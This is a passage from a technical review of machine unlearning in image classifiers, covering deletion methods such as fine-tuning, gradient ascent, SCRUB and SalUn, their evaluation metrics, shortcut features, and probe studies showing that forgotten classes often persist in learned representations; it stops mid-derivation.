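# How machine unlearning changes a classifier's features and its reliance on shortcuts

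## Unlearning, retraining and shortcut features

Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its examples. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) credits the term to Cao and Yang (2015). The best-known motive is legal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the deletion of their data, but deleting a photograph from a disk does not change a network already trained on it. Developers may also want to remove outdated examples, wrong labels, samples that an attacker planted, or data that carry a harmful bias.

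An image classifier can use different features to reach the right answer. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of waterbirds that nearly always appear against water. A network can learn to recognise either the bird or the water, and both rules score well. Deleting examples can change which rule fits the remaining data. The deletion algorithm can also make the network switch rules when training on the remaining data would not.

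### Exact and approximate unlearning

The training examples marked for deletion form the forget set, $D_f$, and the rest form the retain set, $D_r$. The original model, with weights $\theta_o$, is trained on both sets, while the retrained model is trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, distinguish two common kinds of request: class-wise forgetting, where the forget set is every example of one class, and random data forgetting, where it is a random sample from all classes. A retrained model cannot identify a class missing from its training data, but it can still classify many randomly deleted examples correctly because it has learned from similar ones.

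Exact unlearning guarantees that the forget set has no influence on the final weights. Retraining achieves this by construction but requires a full training run for every request. A scheme called SISA reduces the computation needed. The developer splits the data into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each, and after a deletion retrains only the model whose part held the example. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) notes two drawbacks of SISA, a large memory overhead and a departure from the way people normally train models.

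Approximate unlearning starts from $\theta_o$ and edits the weights to approximate the retrained model with much less computation. Retraining involves chance, so the target is a distribution of models. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) defines the target this way and notes that evaluations often use the weaker test of similar outputs. Kurmanji and colleagues relay two objections to using retraining as the standard. First, training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost identical weights, so matching the retrained weights does not prove deletion. Second, retraining with other settings would have given a different model, so failing to match the retrained weights does not prove that unlearning failed. Dolgova and colleagues compare against sets of twenty retrained models, which accounts for chance variation but not for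 different training settings.

Large networks add a further problem. With enough weights, a network can fit its whole training set, so the original model already has the lowest possible loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on the retain set. If the goal were just "a model that fits the retain set", the original would pass untouched. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, therefore define the target as the simplest model that fits the retain set:

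$$\theta_r^* \in \arg\min_\theta R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to } \theta \text{ minimising the loss on } D_r,$$

where $R$ measures complexity, for instance by the size of the weights. This builds a preference for simple rules into the meaning of correct deletion. It describes real retraining only as far as ordinary training does in fact find simple solutions.

### Representation and head

A classifier of the usual kind has the form

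$$f(x) = W^\top \phi(x).$$

All the layers of the classifier except the last turn an image $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, called the representation. The last layer, called the head, is a matrix $W$ with one column for each class. The score of a class is the dot product of its column with $\phi(x)$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

A feature can be present in a model without affecting its predictions. Images with and without the feature may have quite different representations while the head gives that difference no weight. An unlearning method can change every prediction on the forget set by altering the head while leaving the representation largely unchanged. Two models can also produce the same outputs from different representations.

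A linear probe is the usual way to examine a classifier's features separately from its head. The experimenter freezes $\phi$, discards $W$, and trains a new linear classifier to predict some property of the image, such as its class or background colour. High accuracy means that the property can be linearly decoded from the features, but not that the original head used it. If accuracy is low, the features may still encode the property in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

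A probe's result also depends on the data used to train it. In their main experiment, Dolgova and colleagues used ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, and deleted 20 of the classes. Under one method, influence unlearning, the model still classified 100% of the forget set correctly. When they trained a new head on the same representation using the retain set, accuracy on the forget set fell to zero. But the new head had never seen an example of the deleted classes, so it would have scored about zero on any representation. The result is therefore no evidence that the features had gone.

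### The standard methods

Most approximate methods begin at $\theta_o$ and take repeated gradient steps,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla J(\theta),$$

with step size $\eta$. They differ mainly in the loss $J$. Below, $L_r$ and $L_f$ are the average losses on the retain and forget sets, and $D_r$ and $D_f$ with an argument, $D_r(\theta)$ and $D_f(\theta)$, are the average distances on those sets between the current model's class probabilities and the original model's. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree.

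| Method | What the steps minimise | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | $L_r$ | Train a little longer on the retain set and let the rest fade. |
| Gradient ascent (NegGrad) | $-L_f$ | Make the model worse on the forget set. |
| NegGrad+ | $L_r - \lambda L_f$ | Make it worse on the forget set while keeping it good on the retain set. |
| Random labels | $L_f$, with random labels in place of the true ones | Train the model to give arbitrary answers on the forget set. |
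| SCRUB | $-D_f(\theta)$, alternating with $\gamma L_r + \alpha D_r(\theta)$ | Move the outputs away from the original model's on the forget set, and hold them close on the retain set. |
| SalUn | The loss of another method, such as random labels | Change only the weights that matter most for the forget set. |
| Influence unlearning | No repeated steps | Estimate in one calculation how the weights would differ without the forget set. |

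Fine-tuning relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose abilities that further training does not exercise. Its weakness is that a model which already fits the retain set has almost nothing left to correct there. Block and colleagues proved that in the extreme case, where the model fits all its data exactly and the loss is at its minimum, the gradients on the retain and forget sets are zero, so an update built from them only adds whatever random noise the method includes. Classifiers normally train on the cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero, so in practice the first steps are tiny but not zero.

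Gradient ascent has the opposite problem, because it has no built-in stopping point. Block and colleagues trained a small network on 50 points from a sine curve plus five false points at a height of 1.5, then tried to remove the influence of the false points. They measured the largest gap between the network's output and the true curve. The median gap was 3.56 after 10 passes of gradient ascent, 27.7 after 100 and 1,700 after 1,000. With fine-tuning on the retain set, it fell from 3.38 to 1.58 over the same range. The task was curve-fitting rather than image classification, but it shows the divergence clearly.

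NegGrad+ restrains gradient ascent by mixing it with fine-tuning on the retain set. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) describes the mixture with a single weight $\beta$, where $\beta = 1$ gives plain fine-tuning and $\beta = 0$ gives plain gradient ascent. Much of the method's behaviour therefore depends on the choice of $\beta$. Random labelling also has a version that adds fine-tuning on the retain set, for much the same reason.

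SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, uses the original model as a teacher and trains the model under repair, the student, to match it only on the retain set. They found that minimising the whole objective at once made the loss oscillate, because one part pulls the student's outputs toward the teacher's while another pushes them away. SCRUB therefore alternates between a pass over the forget set and a pass over the retain set, with extra retain-set passes at the end to repair any damage.

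*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) updates only the salient weights, which it selects with a gradient-based score. The update rule is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m \odot \nabla J(\theta)$, where $m$ has a one for each selected weight and a zero elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Influence unlearning uses a formula from statistics. In the version of Jia and colleagues,

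$$\theta_u \approx \theta_o + H^{-1} \nabla \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\tfrac{1}{N} - w_i\right) \ell_i(\theta_o),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $w_i$ is $1/|D_r|$ for a retained example and zero for a forgotten one. The gradient part raises the loss on forgotten examples and slightly lowers it on retained ones. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the full training loss, and multiplying by its inverse makes the step longer in directions where the loss curves gently. Nobody can invert that matrix exactly for a large network, so Jia and colleagues estimate the product with a cheaper approximation.

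Unlearning can be much faster than retraining. Jia and colleagues tested a standard network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning took 6% as long as retraining, gradient ascent 2% and influence unlearning 8%. However, Fan and colleagues found that methods that came close to retraining when removing 10% of the data did not necessarily do so at 50%, and that the results of influence unlearning varied a great deal with its settings.

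### The usual scores

Retain accuracy is the share of retain-set examples that the unlearned model labels correctly, and it shows whether the method has damaged what the model was meant to keep. Forget accuracy is the same measure for the forget set. Some papers instead report "unlearning accuracy", which is one minus forget accuracy. Test accuracy measures generalisation, using images outside the training data.

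Jia and colleagues insist that closeness to the retrained model is what counts on each of these, and not a high or low value in itself. The CIFAR-100 results of Dolgova and colleagues show why (percentages, averaged over five runs):

| | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100.0 | 0.0 | 70.8 |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| NegGrad+ | 97.2 | 0.0 | 67.4 |
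| SalUn | 94.9 | 0.9 | 66.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1 | 0.3 | 65.0 |
| Random labels | 93.3 | 0.4 | 65.1 |

Influence unlearning has by far the highest test accuracy in the table, but it failed to unlearn the deleted classes. The retrained model cannot predict those classes, so its 70.8% accuracy is what one would expect if the test images still include them. A higher score means that the unlearned model can still recognize them.

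In membership inference, an attacker looks at a model's output on an example, often just its confidence, and guesses whether the example was in the training data. Jia and colleagues count the forget-set examples that the attacker guesses were not in the training data, so a higher count suggests less leftover information. Kwon and colleagues report a membership score for which lower is better. Figures from different papers are easy to misread because the scores run in opposite directions.

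Making the forget error as high as possible can compromise privacy, because unusually poor performance on one person's photograph suggests that someone asked for its removal. When the purpose is privacy, Kurmanji and colleagues therefore want a forget error no higher than the retrained model's. They add a step to SCRUB for this. When the run ends, they measure the final model's error on held-out images of the same kind as the forget set, then go back to the saved version of the model whose forget error is closest to that figure. When the purpose is to remove a bias, they want the forget error at its maximum, because the forgotten labels were undesirable. This goal departs from the retraining standard, and a method can succeed by one of these definitions and fail by the other.

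All these scores are computed from a model's outputs, so a model that classifies objects by their shape and one that classifies them by their background can get the same scores on every row of the table above.

### Shortcut and core features

A core feature defines the class, as shape does for a handwritten digit. A shortcut feature correlates with the label in the training data without defining the class, like the water behind a waterbird. An example is aligned if the shortcut points to its correct label, as with a waterbird on water, and conflicting if the shortcut points to a wrong one, as with a waterbird in a forest. Kwon and colleagues call these examples "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting".

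Networks tend to learn the easier feature first, an observation that predates its use in unlearning. Kwon and colleagues cite Geirhos and colleagues (2020) for the point that networks pick up shortcuts simpler than the features that determine the class, and Nam and colleagues (2020) for the point that networks learn these shortcuts first. In their own runs, Kwon and colleagues also found that the model fitted the aligned examples quickly and the conflicting ones only later.

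Averaging the loss over examples is plausibly enough to make a classifier rely on a shortcut. In the most lopsided datasets of Kwon and colleagues, the class to be deleted has 995 aligned examples for every 5 conflicting ones, so a rule that uses only the background gets 99.5% of that class right. If the background is also easy to detect, the model can learn this rule in a few gradient steps, and the average loss drops steeply. The aligned examples then contribute little to the gradient, because the model already gets them right. The pressure to learn what a waterbird looks like comes almost entirely from the five conflicting examples in every thousand. That pressure grows with more conflicting examples, and if the shortcut stops predicting the label altogether, the network has to use other features.

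Whether a feature is "core" or a "shortcut" is a human judgement that the training data do not contain. If every retained image of a class has the same colour and no other class has it, a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape are equally correct on those images. A person may know that the colour is an accident, but the retrained model, which is the usual standard for deletion, does not have that information.

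### When a change of feature is correct

Unlearning can make a classifier rely more or less on a shortcut. Whether that change is an error depends on what retraining would have done. Published work includes three different situations.

Deleting data can leave a training set in which a shortcut predicts every label. Block and colleagues built such a case from coloured images of the digits 0 and 1. In the retained images each digit has its own colour, and in the forget set the colours are mismatched. The original model is trained on both sets, so colour is unreliable and it has to use shape. Colour determines the label in the retained images, and Block and colleagues take the retrained model to predict from colour alone because colour is easier to learn. Correct unlearning here therefore means switching from shape to colour. A model that still uses shape may be more useful to its owner, but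 it has kept an ability it gained from the deleted images.

Deletion can also remove the data that made the shortcut the best rule. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a mathematical example in which the shortcut predicts the label everywhere, while a more complicated core feature predicts it correctly on the retain set and backwards on the forget set. In the full data, the core feature's opposite signals cancel, so the original model learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the core feature becomes informative, and a retrained model relies on it so heavily that the shortcut's contribution is negligible. This holds however small the deleted fraction is. To match retraining, an unlearning method would therefore have to teach the model a feature that the original never learned. A method that leaves the model relying on the shortcut has failed, even though it has changed the model very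 little. The proof covers a deliberately tiny network, and how often real datasets balance in this way is an open question.

Kwon and colleagues describe a problem caused by the unlearning method rather than by the remaining data. They used gradient ascent to try to remove a whole class from a model that relied on a shortcut. A model retrained without the class gets none of its examples right. The unlearned model instead lost much of its reliance on the shortcut, and its accuracy rose on the conflicting examples of the class, where the shortcut points to a different label. They call this "shortcut unlearning". Measuring only the model's dependence on background would have shown an improvement, even though the model had become better at recognising some of the images it was meant to forget.

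## What forgetting methods leave in the representation

The simplest way to forget a class through the head alone is to lower its bias, a constant that most heads add to each class's score. Class $k$ scores $w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$, where $w_k$ is the class's column of the head and $b_k$ is its bias. If a developer lowers $b_k$ far enough, no image gets the label $k$. Forget accuracy falls to zero, but $\phi(x)$ still contains everything that distinguished the class.

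*Layer Attack Unlearning* (2023) describes a method designed to change only the classification layer. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) built another to test whether the usual metrics could detect such a method. Their "head distillation" freezes all of a ResNet-18 except the head, then trains the head to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. On CIFAR-10, this took 6.2 seconds and came closer to the retrained model on membership inference than any of the five published methods they compared it with. It was second closest on a measure of distance between outputs.

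Methods that are free to change every layer can also rely on changes to the classification head. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, removed the cat class from a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that several existing methods had made the head's bias for that class strongly negative.

### How the head turns away from a class

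*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect through neural collapse, a pattern that appears in networks trained to near-zero training error. All images of a class get nearly the same representation, close to the class mean $\mu_k$. Measured from their common centre, the class means point as far apart as possible, so with $K$ classes the cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, or $-1/9$ for CIFAR-10. Each head vector $w_k$ points in the same direction as its class mean, and the classifier in effect picks the class whose mean is nearest.

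The agreement between head and features can be measured as

$$\left\| \frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|} - \frac{\mu_k-\mu_G}{\|\mu_k-\mu_G\|} \right\|,$$

where $\mu_G$ is the average of the class means. The value is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues deleted one class from CIFAR-10 with several standard methods. The distance stayed small for the retained classes and grew for the forgotten one, whose images often still formed a cluster.

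They also proved that moving the head is enough. Suppose that collapse is perfect, the class means have unit length and are centred at zero, and unlearning leaves the means where they are. The best head under the NegGrad objective is then

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad w_i \propto \alpha\mu_i + \beta\mu_k \quad (i \neq k),$$

with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's vector has flipped, and the others have tilted slightly toward the forgotten class. A training image of class $k$ has the representation $\mu_k$, so its cosine with its own head vector is $-1$, the lowest possible value. Its cosine with any retained class's vector is

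$$\frac{\beta - \alpha/(K-1)}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta^2-2\alpha\beta/(K-1)}} > -1.$$

A classifier that chooses the class with the highest cosine therefore never chooses $k$ for these images. The proof assumes that the features are fixed, so only the head can change. It does not cover what a method does when every layer can change.

To test the idea on real networks, Gao and colleagues reran the methods with all layers frozen except the last, the head. With one CIFAR-10 class deleted, random labelling of the whole network gave 0% forget accuracy and 92.9% retain accuracy, and the head-only version gave 0% and 93.4%. Fine-tuning the whole network on the retain set left forget accuracy at 47.7%, while fine-tuning only the head brought it to zero. Some methods were exceptions, such as a projection method that failed to forget three CIFAR-10 classes in either version, but for most methods an evaluator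 who saw only these accuracies could not tell whether the features had changed.

### What a linear probe recovers

Gao and colleagues trained their probes on the full training set, including the deleted classes, whereas the CIFAR-100 probe described earlier was trained only on retained classes. They then measured the probes' accuracy on the deleted classes. They used ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and the larger ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Their results include two methods not yet discussed in this report. SVD projects features away from the directions that the forget set occupies. UNSIR trains on noise designed to raise the error on the forgotten class, then repairs the network on retained data.

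The first column of figures below gives the model's own accuracy on the deleted class, and the rest give the probe's accuracy (percentages).

| | Own output, CIFAR-10, 1 class | Probe, CIFAR-10, 1 class | Probe, CIFAR-10, 3 classes | Probe, CIFAR-100, 1 class | Probe, CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Probe, Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Probe, Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 66.1 |
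| Retrained model | 0.0 | 77.4 | 67.3 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 46.4 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.7 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 56.0 | 63.8 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 54.7 |
| SVD | 0.0 | 61.8 | 83.6 | 67.0 | 74.1 | 60.4 | 63.6 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
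| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 67.6 | 61.2 | 61.1 |

After unlearning by random labelling, the model never predicts the deleted CIFAR-10 class, yet a probe (a new head trained on the same features) identifies it 92.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues tracked one such run, in which they deleted the aeroplane class. The model's accuracy on aeroplanes dropped to zero within the first few steps, while the probe's accuracy barely changed during the run.

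The second row shows that a probe can recognise the deleted class even from the features of the retrained model, which never saw that class. The probe reaches 77.4% there, so high probe accuracy does not by itself show that the method has failed. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports a similar result for each class of a ten-class dataset in turn. The retrained model's own accuracy on the missing class was 0%, while a probe's was between 69.4% and 86.4%. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transfer. Features learned for trucks and birds presumably also help to describe an aeroplane, and the probe's training data supply the missing label. A probe trained this way measures how easily someone could learn the class from the features, not whether the network has kept something from the deleted images.

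A forgetting method is therefore at fault only if the probe scores higher on its features than on the retrained model's. In four of the six settings, every method leaves the deleted classes easier to read than retraining does, and for 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes the gap is at least 24 points. With one CIFAR-10 class deleted, random labels and SalUn are 15 points above the retrained model, while NegGrad+, SVD and SCRUB are below it. With one CIFAR-100 class deleted, all seven methods are below it, because the retrained model's features separate the unseen class better than the original model's do. Cases below the retrained model make up 10 of the 42 comparisons, although Gao and colleagues call them rare.

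The size of the probe's training set also seems to matter. Jeon and colleagues trained a new head for each model on a random 2% of CIFAR-10. The retrained model then recognised at most 41% of the forgotten class's test images, while SalUn, random labels and Bad-T each exceeded 82%. This gap of more than 40 points compares with 15 in Gao and colleagues' test on the same dataset and network, though the two groups' training runs may differ in other ways. A head trained on few labelled examples has to rely on separation that is already easy to find, so a smaller training set seems to make the probe a more sensitive test.

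Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *One-Point Contraction*, a paper revised in August 2026, recover a forgotten class without training on any of its images. They take a small calibration set that excludes the forget set and fit one linear map $A$ such that

$$A\,\phi_u(x) \approx \phi_o(x),$$

where $\phi_u$ and $\phi_o$ are the unlearned and original representations. Mapping a forgotten image's features through $A$ puts them back in the space that the original head can read. Across 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, this restored forget accuracy to near the original model's level. The abstract puts the difference at "a few percent" and the introduction at 5–15%.

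The result is striking because the map has no chance to learn the class from new labels. However, the method uses the original model, whose head still contains the forgotten class's vector, so it is more useful as a diagnosis than as an attack. Jung and colleagues conclude that current methods merely apply an invertible linear distortion to the features. Their main figure doesn't fully support this conclusion because it measures recovery against the original model, and a linear map might also partly recover the original features from those of a retrained model. The same limitation applies to *FG-OrIU* (2026), which reports that new heads recovered 15–70% of the original performance after successive deletions.

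### An index with retraining as its zero

Jeon and colleagues build the missing comparison into their measure, the Information Difference Index. Let $Y$ be 1 for an image in the forget set and 0 for any other, and let $Z_\ell$ be the features at layer $\ell$. The mutual information $I(Z_\ell; Y)$ is the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about $Y$. To estimate it, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to layer $\ell$, reset the later layers, and train those to tell forgotten images from retained ones. Their training objective is a lower bound on the mutual information, so the better the new layers do, the higher the estimate. The index then adds up the differences from the retrained model:

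$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left[ I(Z^{u}_\ell;Y) - I(Z^{r}_\ell;Y) \right]}{\sum_\ell \left[ I(Z^{o}_\ell;Y) - I(Z^{r}_\ell;Y) \right]},$$

with $u$, $r$ and $o$ for the unlearned, retrained and original models. A value of 1 means that the features separate the forget set as well as the original's do. A value of 0 matches retraining, and a negative value means that the method has removed more than retraining would. In practice they use only the later blocks of the network, since the original and retrained models hardly differ in the early ones.

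| | CIFAR-10, 1 class | ImageNet-1K, 5 classes | CIFAR-10, 500 random images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head distillation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Random labels | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Head distillation scores exactly 1 because it does not change the features. The other rows give little support for a fixed ranking of methods. SCRUB is close to retraining when it deletes one CIFAR-10 class. But it keeps half of the excess information when it deletes five classes from ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Random labelling keeps all of the excess information in the same ImageNet-1K test, but almost none after random deletions.

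A low index can also accompany a bad result. An untrained network with random weights scores −1.28 on CIFAR-10 because it has little information about anything. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) note that some methods on CIFAR-100 had a low index but also lost a good deal of test accuracy, a sign of damage to features that the retained classes needed. The index also cannot show whether a core feature or a shortcut separates the forget set from other images, because $Y$ records only whether an image is in the forget set; testing this requires a probe trained on the shortcut's own label.

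### Features at ImageNet scale

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, deleted 100 random classes from ImageNet-1K and compared whole representations instead of looking for one class. Their first measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. For a fixed set of images, the experimenter fills a matrix $K$ with the similarity between every pair of images according to one model's features, and a matrix $L$ with the same similarities according to another's. Then

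$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

where HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, centres both matrices and adds up the products of their matching entries. CKA is 1, or 100%, when the two models see the same pattern of likeness among the images, even if one set of features is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other.

Their second measure is transfer. They compute features for images from another dataset, then label each image in a 20% test set by a vote of its five nearest neighbours among the other 80%. The datasets include Office-Home, with 65 kinds of everyday object, and CUB, with 200 bird species. The table gives their ResNet-50 results as percentages. Pseudo-labelling relabels each forgotten image with the retained class to which the original model assigns the highest probability, and DUCK moves the forgotten image's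 features toward the centre of the nearest wrong class.

| | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | CKA with retrained model, Office-Home | Transfer, Office-Home | Transfer, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 80.1 | 89.8 | 80.3 | 43.4 |
| Retrained model | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 77.3 | 36.9 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 91.6 | 80.3 | 43.3 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 90.7 | 79.8 | 39.0 |
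| Fine-tuning | 9.9 | 79.5 | 87.6 | 78.4 | 39.0 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 68.9 | 74.7 | 42.2 |
| SalUn | 10.4 | 19.7 | 9.7 | 38.5 | 8.0 |
| Random labels | 6.3 | 14.3 | 6.3 | 44.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 29.7 | 10.4 |

The bird column is the clearest evidence that features survive. Retraining without the 100 classes lowered the score on birds by 6.5 points. Pseudo-labelling lowered it by 0.1, although its forget accuracy of 1% suggests a nearly perfect deletion.

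The CKA results are harder to interpret. Every method produced features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning is shallow, but some of the similarity is expected because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights, while the retrained model starts from scratch. The 100% in the table comes from comparing the retrained model with itself, and a second retraining run would presumably score lower. Dolgova and colleagues' feature discrepancy allows for such variation between runs by using sets of retrained models. The original is also already 89.8% similar to the retrained model, which leaves very little room for improvement. Kim and colleagues combine CKA and transfer into one score, on which pseudo-labelling gets 0.84 and DUCK 0.85. The original model would score about 0.81 by the same formula.

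"Top Class-wise Forgetting" is a harder test that was proposed because the retrained model's features differed too little from the original's. It deletes the ImageNet classes most similar to those in the transfer dataset. Without close substitutes in the retain set, the retrained model's features differ more from the original's. As the number of deleted classes rose from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling's output score stayed high but its representation score fell.

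Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn (the bottom three rows of the table) failed in a different way. They damaged the representation so badly that even objects unrelated to the deletion became hard to tell apart. Kim and colleagues ran these three methods without the retain set, and retain accuracy was below 20%, which was enough to detect the problem without examining the network's features. In Jeon and colleagues' test with five deleted ImageNet classes, SalUn kept 86% retain accuracy, so it does not always cause this collapse.

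### Collateral forgetting

An average can hide smaller damage. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) say collateral forgetting occurs when unlearning worsens predictions outside the forget set that retraining would have left intact. The retrained model is the right baseline here too, because retraining also changes some predictions, and those changes are correct. Dolgova and Stich deleted the nines from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using gradient ascent and random labels. The closer another digit's representations were to those of the nines, the more accuracy it lost relative to retraining.

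A linear model shows why. Suppose a developer deletes one example with features $x_f$ by gradient ascent. For a squared loss, every step changes the weights by some multiple of $x_f$. The prediction for another example $x_q$ therefore moves in proportion to the dot product $\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$. For linear regression with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Dolgova and Stich prove that the expected extra squared error on a retained example, compared with retraining, is

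$$\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2 \, c\,\sigma^2,$$

up to a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. The factor $c$ depends on the deleted example and on the number and size of the steps, but not on $x_q$. An example at right angles to the deleted one escapes, and one that points the same way takes the full effect.

Training on random labels damages retained examples in a similar way. Dolgova and Stich analyse a logistic model with enough parameters to fit all its data. Without weight decay, the error in a retained example's score is a weighted sum of the changes in the forgotten examples' scores, where the weights depend on how far the forgotten examples can be combined to reproduce the retained one. Continued training on coin-flip labels drives the forgotten examples' scores toward zero, which means a 50:50 guess. A retrained model would usually give them nonzero scores, based on similar images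 still in its training data.

Fine-tuning on the full retain set repairs only part of this. In the same model, it makes predictions on the retained examples match those of a retrained model. But a new image whose features overlap with the deleted directions can still get the wrong score, because the retained examples do not determine that score. Accuracy on the retain set can therefore be perfect while accuracy on test images near the forget set is worse. These proofs assume fixed features, which a deep network can change, but the MNIST result follows the predicted pattern. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models.

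Dolgova and Stich replace the random labels with a better guess at what a retrained model would predict. They train a small network on the retained images nearest to the forget set and use its class probabilities as labels for the forgotten images. When they deleted part of a class from CIFAR-100, their method brought the model substantially closer to a retrained one, especially near the forget set.

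Hatami and colleagues measured how differently each unlearned network represented the two classes in every pair, then subtracted the corresponding values for a retrained network. Some methods had kept the forgotten class too distinct, and others had distorted the relations among retained classes. The researchers also used probes to measure "selectivity", or how far a method suppresses evidence of the forgotten class without degrading the retained ones. Several methods scored near zero or below.

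### Taking the class out of the features

Gao and colleagues' remedy is a class-mean classifier, in which each head vector must equal the current mean of its class's features. An unlearning method can therefore change the model's predictions only by moving the features. This makes forgetting much harder. After random labelling is used to delete one CIFAR-10 class, the model still recognises 80.7% of that class, compared with 0% for the ordinary version. UNSIR does best, with 12.9% of the class still recognised from the model's own output and 31.2% from a probe.

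They state that probes on these models consistently find less of the forgotten class than probes on the retrained model. In their table, however, this is false in 11 of 30 cases, and only UNSIR is below the retrained model in every setting. A probe reaches 31.2% on UNSIR, compared with 77.4% on the retrained model. If the goal is to match the retrained model, a result this low means that UNSIR has lost general features it should have kept.

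Jung and colleagues explicitly rank thorough erasure above imitation of a retrained model. Their method shrinks every forgotten image's representation toward zero so that no linear map can separate the classes again. This may be what a model's owner wants when removing a harmful class, but if the forgotten image is one person's photograph, its unusually small representation could reveal the deletion, just as an unusually high error can.

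Jeon and colleagues aim to match the retrained model instead. Their method, COLA, first pulls the retained images of each class into tight clusters, which draws the forgotten images into those clusters as well, and then fine-tunes the network on the retain set. It scores 0.01 on their index for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for ImageNet-1K, with test accuracy within 0.3 points of the retrained model's on both. The same group designed the method and the index, so a test with someone else's measure would be stronger evidence.

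Hatami and colleagues edit the weights directly, without gradient steps. At each layer they average the inputs for every class and remove from the forgotten class's average whatever a combination of the retained averages can reproduce. The remainder, scaled to unit length, is a direction $q$ specific to the forgotten class. They then change the next layer's weights to

$$W' = W\left(I - \alpha\, q q^\top\right).$$

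With $\alpha = 1$, the next layer no longer responds to movement along $q$. The method keeps $\alpha$ small in early layers, where classes share features such as edges, and raises it in deep layers, where features are more class-specific. The paper claims a closer match to retraining than "some of the prior methods". The final edit changes only the head, so the edits to earlier layers determine how much information about the forgotten class a new head could still extract.

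## Comparing an unlearned model's features with a retrained model's

Developers often keep training a model after unlearning, for example to fit a new head for another task, add new data or process the next deletion request. If an unlearned model and a retrained one give the same answers from different representations, this further training can make their answers diverge. Dolgova and colleagues calculated the size of the divergence in the simplest case, a single gradient step on the head. They then built a measure of the features that an unlearned model lacks, and of those it has in excess, compared with a retrained one.

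### One step on the head

Suppose that a retrained model (subscript $r$) and an unlearned model (subscript $u$) give identical class scores to each of $N$ images. Someone picks one labelled image, $x_i$, and takes one step of size $\eta$ on each model's head, leaving the representations frozen. Because the scores are equal, the gradient of the loss with respect to them, $g_i$, is also the same for both models. The step adds $-\eta\,\phi(x_i)g_i^\top$ to the head, which changes the scores of any image $x_j$ by $-\eta\,g_i$ times the dot product $\langle\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\rangle$. The two models now disagree about $x_j$ by

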